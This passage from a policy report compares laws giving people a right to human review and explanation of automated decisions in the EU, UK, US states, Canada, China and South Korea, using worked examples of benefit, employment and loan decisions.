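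Uber said that it strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It also said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. Policy changes made since 2022 may support a lower fine, but they do not rebut the finding about what happened before them. Uber's assurance about automated deactivations also covers only permanent ones, and even a temporary deactivation can cost a driver a week's income.

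Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The appeal may reveal little about how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found that there had been none. A court could still clarify how large the fine for such a violation should be.

The same drivers' complaints had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million against Uber, for other breaches of the GDPR. The three fines total about €1.1 billion. None of it goes to the drivers, who have to claim any compensation for lost earnings separately. The latest fine is large enough to give other companies a strong reason to put a human in the process, but it came at least four years after the drivers lost their income.

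### What platform workers gain

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, deals with this kind of work more directly. It covers digital labour platforms, companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website. It protects both employees and self-employed people when software manages them.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other equally harmful decision. A platform may use software to flag a driver's suspicious trips, but it cannot have the software lock the driver out, even if the driver has agreed to it. This comes closer to a true right to a human decision than anything in the GDPR.

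Workers can also ask for a human review of other significant decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job. They have this right even if software only supported the decision, so a platform cannot refuse a review on the grounds that an employee approved the decision. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

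Platforms must also check at least every two years how their automated systems affect workers, and the people who do this need the training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or other penalties for using that authority. Without this protection, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve whatever the system proposes, a problem that the word "meaningful" leaves open in the GDPR.

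Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Even after that date, a worker generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. In a country that has missed the deadline, courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where that is not enough, a driver may have to fall back on Article 22.

The directive would help Agnes only if she found her care shifts through a platform. It does not apply to the benefits office or the college, although losing rent support can do as much harm as losing an account with Uber.

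### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses the problem through how systems are designed. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for selecting job applicants or students, assessing whether people are creditworthy, and granting or withdrawing public benefits. The software at Agnes's benefits office and her college would probably count as high-risk.

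Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

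These duties apply whether or not a human makes the final decision, so they cover many cases outside Article 22. They could also make human review under the GDPR more useful, because a caseworker who can't see why Agnes scored 81 has little basis for overruling the score.

But Article 14 does not give Agnes a right to have anyone reconsider her case. An office could comply by having a trained employee monitor the system's results and intervene when something looks wrong, without opening Agnes's file. The Act requires humans to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 86 does give some people a right to an explanation.

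The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the amendment on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, before the two reached an agreement (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

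Many systems already in use by then will be exempt until their developers change the design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Article 22 already applies to Agnes's benefits office, but if the office keeps its present fraud model, it could have more than three years before anyone can hold it to Article 14.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

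On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One part amended the AI Act, and another, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under certain conditions. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of campaign groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change may matter less than EDRi suggests, because "you may not do this unless" and "you may do this only if" allow the same things when the same conditions follow. The new wording could still influence judges, who tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

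EDRi's other objection is stronger. The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception, so that a company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" even if a human could have made it. A bank that receives 50 loan applications a day and has enough staff to read them would struggle to show, under the regulators' guidelines, that it needs a solely automated system. Under the proposal, its staff's ability to do the work would not count against it. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, but many more would have to use it to get a human to look at their case.

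Governments initially seemed unwilling to accept this. The Council circulated its first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* said the proposal to weaken the article was no longer there.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. But it also amended the article again, and its preamble stated that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive. This compares automated methods only with one another, so the company would not have to consider whether a human, such as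 a loan officer, could make the decision instead. The draft thus met EDRi's objection to the wording but kept the permission to automate decisions that humans could make, which is likely to have more practical effect.

On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The debate around the mandate has concerned cookies, pseudonymised data and the use of personal data to train AI. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarises its main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. The mandate may still change that article, because a looser contract exception is easy to overlook among so many changes. The May draft is the best available guide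 to what the governments want, but the wording they agreed in October may differ.

Parliament may take a different position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament can't begin negotiating with the Council until it settles its position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 continues to apply, along with the narrow reading of "necessary" in the regulators' guidelines.

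## What do laws outside the European Union require?

Most of the laws considered here let an organisation automate a decision and require human review only afterwards, if at all. They differ in what triggers the right, whether a human must act before the decision or only after it, what the person may demand, and which decisions are exempt. The trigger is especially important, because a right that covers only decisions made without human involvement no longer applies once an employee takes a real part in them.

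### Britain's permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, these have allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone. Organisations still need a lawful ground for using people's data, but they no longer have to meet one of Article 22's three exceptions.

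In return, the new articles in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* require the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Britain has put into law the word "meaningful", which EU regulators put in their guidelines.

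Agnes would have less protection in Britain before a decision and possibly more after it. The benefits office could suspend her rent support automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions. But she could then demand human intervention under Article 22C, even if a statute authorised the automated decision. Under the EU's Article 22, her right to human intervention in that case would depend on the safeguards in the statute.

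Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

A minister may change how far these protections reach by making regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, though Parliament must approve them. If the regulations counted a brief check by a clerk as meaningful, people whose cases had received one would lose all four safeguards. In March, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expanded its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), to include advice on when the new articles apply.

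### Colorado's wider trigger

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law can still apply when a human makes the final decision, so having a manager approve each score does not by itself exempt an employer.

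People have a right to human review only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or dismissal. The organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person may then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

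This definition is demanding, but the organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute also excludes routine scheduling, so Agnes could not use it to challenge an ordinary shift. It applies to public benefits, but it excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, and that exclusion might cover her fraud score.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Before taking action, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time post.

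Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. It would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and would bar automated decision-making software from assisting with the review. The organisation would have to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible" and answer within 45 days.

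The draft also makes it harder to refuse a review because of cost. The organisation must prove that a review would be commercially unreasonable, and the draft presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. In one example, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of alleged violations, even though an investigation had already cleared her. The reviewer must consider that evidence, because running the software again would repeat the mistake.

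In another example, the reviewer has to do much less. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. This review would catch a malfunction, but not a misleading score. It also fits poorly with the statute's requirement to consider the available primary evidence.

Under the revised draft that the department issued on 6 October, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may independently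 reach the same conclusion as the software.

But an employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. If it failed to rebut it, the main consequences would be a notice and a right to ask for another review, which are modest burdens compared with a ban.

Crenshaw also maintains that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This account omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. Others want the rules to go further. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records of what the reviewer actually considered.

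### Opting out or appealing in California

California's privacy regulator has made rules on automated decision-making technology that impose duties on businesses from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if the business uses the software's output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules with Colorado's statute.

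A business must tell people about the technology before using it and normally let them opt out, which means asking the business to decide by another process. If a landlord uses software to choose tenants, for example, an applicant could opt out without waiting for the software to reject her.

The landlord does not have to let applicants opt out of the automated decision if rejected applicants can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. Applicants can then challenge the decision only after it has been made.

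Suppose 1,000 people apply to rent apartments and the landlord's software rejects 700. If applicants can opt out of the software, the landlord must be ready to assess any of the 1,000 by another method, whereas if he offers an appeal instead, he needs a human only for the rejected applicants who use it. Many businesses will probably find the appeal cheaper, although applicants could lose an apartment while they wait for an answer.

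A business does not have to offer either option if it uses software only to assess someone's ability to do the job or the coursework when deciding whether to hire or admit them, provided that the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could cover a college's admissions software. The rules do not apply to small businesses that handle little personal data. They also do not apply to government agencies, such as Agnes's benefits office.

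### A human before the decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about a system's risks before using it. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, which cover effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. At levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement.

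A person benefits from this rule without having to know about the system or ask for a human. But she cannot choose the system's level, which depends on a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. A system moves from level II to level III when its score rises from 50% to 51%, and this threshold determines who gets a human decision-maker. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive does not create a new appeal, and it exempts national security systems.

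From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system to have a human corroborate the output. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

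Corroboration can require very little of the reviewer, who may consult personnel files, colleagues or witnesses but may also use only the data that produced the output. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation". The final version dropped those words, so a reviewer may now be able to confirm a score by checking that the software added up its figures correctly.

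Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, an employee learns that an automated system was used only when the employer announces the decision. The notice must give a contact person and say that a human corroborated the system's output. The employee can then request a description of the data about her that the system used, but she has no right under the Act to have the decision reconsidered. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have required advance notice, and that the bill's author left that requirement out of the new one.

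Employees cannot sue under the Act. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That is small for a large company, but the commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Some union agreements can waive the Act, and it exempts systems needed to meet certain federal aviation, defence and security requirements.

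### The right to refuse in China and South Korea

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people switch off automated recommendations. If an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may also demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone. The article lists no exceptions for contracts or consent, so this right, as written, is broader than the EU's.

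Article 24 is also vague. It does not define a major effect, set a deadline or specify what a human must do after a refusal. A person can go to court if a company rejects her request, but the company could argue that an employee took part in the decision. As with any right to object, she can use the right to refuse only if she knows about the software.

Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse completely automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties, unless the decision rests on their consent, a legal requirement or a contract. A bank that relies on its contract with a borrower can therefore reject the borrower's refusal. The EU, by contrast, guarantees human intervention when a decision rests on consent or a contract.

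She can still ask for an explanation, and the detailed rules let her submit her views and ask the company to consider them. When a refusal is valid, the company must normally stop applying the decision or have a human make it again. The article does not cover automatic decisions by public authorities, so it would not apply to a fully automated suspension of Agnes's rent support.

| Law | Trigger | When a human acts | What the person may demand | Main exceptions |
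|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After, on request | Information, a hearing of her views, human intervention, a way to contest | Stricter limits for sensitive data |
| California privacy rules | Significant business decision without human involvement | After an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | Information, and an opt-out or appeal | Some hiring and admissions tools |
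| California SB 947 | Employer relies mainly on software for discipline or dismissal | Before | Description of her data | Some union agreements and federal requirements |
| Colorado statute | Software materially influences an adverse decision | After, on request | Explanation, correction, human review | Commercially unreasonable reviews, fraud prevention |
| Canada's directive | Federal system at level III or IV | Before | Information about existing appeals | National security systems |
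| China's Article 24 | Solely automated decision with a major effect | After a refusal | Explanation, refusal | None listed |
| South Korea's Article 37-2 | Completely automated decision with a significant effect | After a valid refusal | Explanation, consideration of her views, refusal | Consent, contract or law (refusal only); automatic decisions by public authorities |

### A warehouse worker's score

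SmarterArticles reports that in 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings or terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. Between August 2017 and September 2018, the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff.

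Imagine Ray, who packs parcels at a large private warehouse. Software scores his productivity, and the company dismisses anyone who scores below 60. Ray scores 55 because his scanner was idle for 95 minutes a shift. The scanner was broken for 50 of those minutes, but the software records only that it was idle.

From July 2027, California will require a human to check Ray's score before the company dismisses him. If the reviewer asks Ray's supervisor about it, the reviewer will probably learn about the scanner, and the company is not allowed to use a score that the reviewer finds misleading. If the reviewer only opens the activity log, she will see the same 95 minutes and may confirm the score. Ray can't correct her beforehand, because the company doesn't have to tell him about the review until it dismisses him.

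Ray might still get an appeal under California's privacy rules, which still apply alongside SB 947. If the reviewer ignored other relevant information, her check may not count as human involvement under those rules, in which case the company would owe him an opt-out or an appeal. If she considered everything relevant before the dismissal, the rules would not entitle him to either, even if she made a mistake.

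In Colorado the company could dismiss Ray on the score alone and have a human review the decision only afterwards. It has 30 days to send him the explanation. Under the August draft, it would have another 45 days to answer his request for a review, so he could wait 75 days even if he asked as soon as the explanation arrived. He could tell the reviewer about the scanner, an opportunity that SB 947 does not guarantee in California. But he might go unpaid while he waits, because the draft requires the company to suspend the dismissal only where possible. The company could also argue that a review was commercially unreasonable.

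In Ontario, Canada's directive would not entitle Ray to human involvement at any stage, because it binds federal departments and not private companies. He could still challenge the dismissal under ordinary employment law. He would have a better chance of explaining the broken scanner if he did the same job in Montreal, because Quebec's private-sector privacy law lets people present their observations on a solely automated decision to an employee who can review it.

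## What must people be told before they can contest a decision?

The person affected by a mistake is often best placed to spot it, but only if she knows what the decision was based on. Imagine Nadia, who earns €24,000 a year and applies for a bank loan. Her file lists debts of €9,000. Software refuses the loan, and the bank writes that her debts are too high for her income. Nadia understands this reason. But €4,000 of the debt belongs to another woman with the same name, and Nadia can't discover this because the letter doesn't list the debts.

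The bank's reason accurately describes what its software did, but Nadia would have been given the same reason if all the debts were hers. *Beyond Explanation* distinguishes explanation, which is about why an institution made a decision, from contestation, which is about whether the decision was correct. The institution chooses what an explanation includes, so Nadia has to be able to check the facts herself to contest the decision.

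When American lenders refuse someone, they must send an "adverse action" notice with specific reasons, such as a high ratio of debt to income. *Beyond Explanation* considers this one of the world's most developed systems of its kind, but objects that an applicant cannot confirm the ratio, compare herself with similar applicants or test whether removing a disputed debt would change the result. American law offers slightly more than this suggests, because someone refused over a credit report can also get a free copy and dispute the entries. Nadia could therefore find the other woman's debt. But the bank would not have to reconsider its refusal once the report was corrected, and she would not know whether the refusal had depended on the €4,000.

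### What the GDPR requires a company to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk.

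The agency told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally and that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although CK had received no further information.

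CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to give her the scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check all this.

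The EU judges set a different standard, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A national court may be satisfied if the company explains how far different data would have changed the result.

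CK would have found the expert's list hard to read, but with help she could have recalculated her score. The explanation that the judges required is easier to understand but harder to check, which is a problem here because the company's account seemed to contradict the facts. The judges partly addressed this by pointing out that another part of Article 15 gives people access to their data, including the credit profile behind the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given CK. Nadia would find access to her data more useful than the explanation, because she would see a debt she did not recognise.

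A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. This stops companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret, but the process can be slow. CK got this ruling more than five years after the Austrian court had found in her favour. A judge may also see information that the person cannot see and so cannot dispute.

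### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 15(1)(h) is much less certain to help when a human takes a real part in a decision. If a loan officer had weighed Nadia's application, the bank would still have to show her the data but might not have to explain the software. Article 86 of the AI Act can cover such cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

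EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect beside the GDPR. That may be true of solely automated decisions, but the GDPR right is weakest when a human has signed the refusal. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not state this, and a bank might claim that "your debts are too high" covers the main elements of its decision.

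It is also unclear when the right begins. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The final text of the amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III, on high-risk systems, until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading people have had the right since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

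The exemption for older systems may release Agnes's benefits office from Article 86 until August 2030. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed. Until it applies, many people will not know there is a system to ask about.

### The smallest change that would reverse the result

A company can explain how different data would have changed a result by giving a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this method in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. If x is the person's data and f is the model, the software looks for altered data, x′, that solve this problem:

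minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ threshold

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, both in thousands of euros:

score = 30 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

Nadia scores 30 + 48 − 27 = 51, and the bank requires 60. Several changes would give her the nine points she needs. The table shows two measures of distance. One adds up the changes in thousands of euros, and the other counts each change in debt double, on the assumption that paying off €1,000 is harder than earning €1,000 more.

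| Change | New score | Distance, equal weights | Distance, debt counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up €4,500 | 60 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Debt down €3,000 | 60 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Income up €1,500 and debt down €2,000 | 60 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If debt and income have equal weights, the smallest change is to reduce her debt by €3,000. If debt counts double, the smallest change is to earn €4,500 more. Both statements are true, and the bank decides which one she hears when it sets the weights.

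Either answer could mislead her. With her real debt of €5,000, Nadia's score would be 30 + 48 − 15 = 63, so she already qualifies. If she trusts the bank's explanation, she may spend a year paying off €3,000 to get a loan the bank should have given her immediately.

Some counterfactuals are also useless as advice. Nadia can't become five years younger, and she may have no way to earn another €4,500. Software can exclude impossible changes, but the counterfactuals it produces are still based on the bank's existing rule. If the formula deducted points for living in a poor district, Nadia might be told that she would have got the loan at another address. She would learn that her address counted against her, but not whether the bank should have considered it.

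Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, accept that counterfactual explanations take few resources to produce, don't require examining the model's inner workings and make sense to most people. But they think such explanations are better suited to recourse, which means helping someone get a different decision in future, than to contestability, which they define as having enough information to demand that an institution revoke a past decision.

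They describe counterfactuals as an inefficient way to find errors in data. In Nadia's case, the explanation at least mentions debt, which might make her suspicious. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly instead, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, with equal weights, would still be a reduction in debt, and she would have no reason to check the income figure. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

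### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual technical explanations do not justify overturning a decision. For example, an explanation might show that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This seems absurd, and she may rightly conclude that the model makes mistakes about people like her. But nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, and its decision about her may still be correct. It can also be correct to treat two very similar people differently, since a lender may have to refuse someone aged 17 and accept someone aged 18.

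They look instead for evidence that should persuade an institution by its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and its threshold reflects how much risk it accepts. The clearest case is wrong data. If Nadia proves that she owes €5,000, and the model approves her with that figure, the bank can keep refusing her only by doubting the model it relies on. To make this argument, she has to see her data and find out what the model does with the corrected figure.

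A person may also have evidence that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers her professor's accusation of cheating with early drafts and handwritten notes. They argue that people should be able to submit such evidence against an algorithm's decision too. They also prove that if an institution makes the best possible use of its evidence, considering more will not increase its mistakes on average. Real institutions don't use evidence this well. The bank has no formula for the value of a letter from Nadia's new employer, so she would have to persuade someone there that it matters.

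The remaining ground for a challenge that Freiesleben and colleagues give is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate overall produce different decisions about the same person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

Suppose the bank trains ten such models, and seven refuse an applicant while three approve her. Given her data and the bank's threshold, only one of these answers can be correct. If the bank should approve her, seven models are wrong. If it should refuse her, three are wrong. At least 30% of the models are therefore wrong about her:

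share of models that are wrong ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

The 30% figure means that if the bank had picked one of these models at random, it would have had at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, the bank's model is right and the three that disagree with it are wrong. The figure is a good reason for someone to look at her file, but on its own a weak reason to give her the loan.

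Agreement between the models would not prove that a refusal was right, either. The calculation assumes that the data are correct, and all ten models might refuse Nadia because they use the same wrong figure for her debt.

### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* proposes "evidentiary rights", which would let people gather evidence about a decision before they go to court. After a refusal, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could enter up to 50 variations of their data and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. The institution would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision.

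The paper illustrates this with Maria, a 58-year-old whom hiring software rejects because her score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would not automatically get her an interview, but she could appeal, and the employer would have to explain why the year should matter so much. An ordinary counterfactual explanation might never have mentioned her graduation year, because the employer would choose which facts to vary.

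To support the proposal, the paper analyses 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025. People with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 for people without access. In four of the cases without access, the institution had given a detailed explanation, but the people contesting the decisions still lost.

The paper attributes most of this difference to selection, since lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove. The way it classified the cases may also have widened the gap. A single researcher classified them all, and counted borderline cases as having access to evidence if the people bringing them could make specific, testable claims, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. The figures therefore do not show that access to evidence wins cases. The four failures fit the argument that an explanation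 is not enough, but that is a very small number of cases.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to test a model and to learn how far similar models disagree about them. This goes well beyond what the Court of Justice decided in CK's case. The judges confirmed that she could see her data, but suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company could meet that standard using variations it chose itself.

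### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Institutions worry that people who can test a system will learn to cheat it. A dishonest claimant could try different patterns of income until the fraud score fell below the threshold, then report that pattern. *Beyond Explanation* argues that a limit of 50 tests would prevent people from working out the whole model, and that for fraud detection only licensed representatives should have access. It also notes that testers have investigated discrimination in American housing since 1968 despite similar worries.

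The limit protects the formula less than it might seem to if the system returns exact scores. Anyone could work out the bank's formula for income and debt from three well-chosen tests, and 50 tests could be enough for a formula of the same type that uses 49 facts. Complex models are harder to copy, but several applicants could pool their results. The bank could reveal less by showing only whether each variation would pass. It could also accept only documented corrections, which would be enough for Nadia but not for Maria.

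Learning the rule is sometimes harmless. If applicants find out that a bank prefers people with less debt and pay off what they owe, the bank gets safer borrowers. Gaming does harm when people can change what the system measures without changing what the institution cares about, as when a claimant spreads out payments to look honest. Institutions can also cheat by making the tested version of a system behave better than the one they actually use. *Beyond Explanation* compares this to fraud in car emissions tests and recommends unannounced checks by regulators.

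Companies have a weaker case for keeping people's own data secret than for refusing to let them test the model, because data such as Nadia's debts are facts about her, not something the bank created. Repeated tests can reveal something about how the model works, so the procedure that the EU judges required for trade secrets would be useful here too. An authority could run the corrected data through the model itself and tell the applicant only the result.

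Some philosophers cited by Huang and Grote object that a right to an explanation holds software to a higher standard than people. A human loan officer does not have to let applicants try out 50 versions of their application. But an applicant can ask the officer about the €4,000 and get an answer, whereas a system that accepts no questions needs a substitute for that conversation.

Cost is the most practical objection. A bank would have to train and check several models to measure how far they disagreed, and pay staff to read applicants' evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an institution that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all. That is a reasonable demand for Agnes's rent support, but harder to justify for a €10 phone contract, where a review could cost more than the contract is worth. Listing the debts in Nadia's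 refusal letter would cost the bank almost nothing, and she could see from the list that one of them was not hers.

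## Does human review correct the machine's mistakes?

Even if Nadia proves that €4,000 of the debt is not hers, someone at the bank still has to change the decision. Laws that guarantee human review assume this person will usually correct the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption on child-welfare staff, judges, recruiters and bankers, with mixed results.

The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 950 honest claimants and 400 dishonest ones. If caseworkers look at every flagged case before any payment stops, and clear 20% of the honest claimants, 190 honest people keep their money and 760 lose it. The office could still truthfully say that a human checked every case.

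Even the 190 may have little to do with the caseworkers' judgement. If the caseworkers also clear 20% of the dishonest claimants, 1,080 people remain flagged, and 70% of them are honest, the same share as before. The office could have got the same result by clearing every fifth file. The number of decisions that reviewers overturn is therefore a poor measure of how good they are. Their review helps only if they clear honest people at a higher rate than dishonest ones.

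To clear Agnes for a good reason, a caseworker must first notice that her score is wrong, even though it looks like everyone else's. He then needs information the model lacked, such as payslips showing that she works for two agencies with different paydays. He must also dare to overrule the software, knowing he may have to answer for it if she turns out to be a fraudster.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

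*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two errors caused by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as when a caseworker stops Agnes's payments because of her score. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for example, may rely on automatic cues instead of looking for information themselves. Earlier studies linked the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and found less of it among people who had to account for their decisions.

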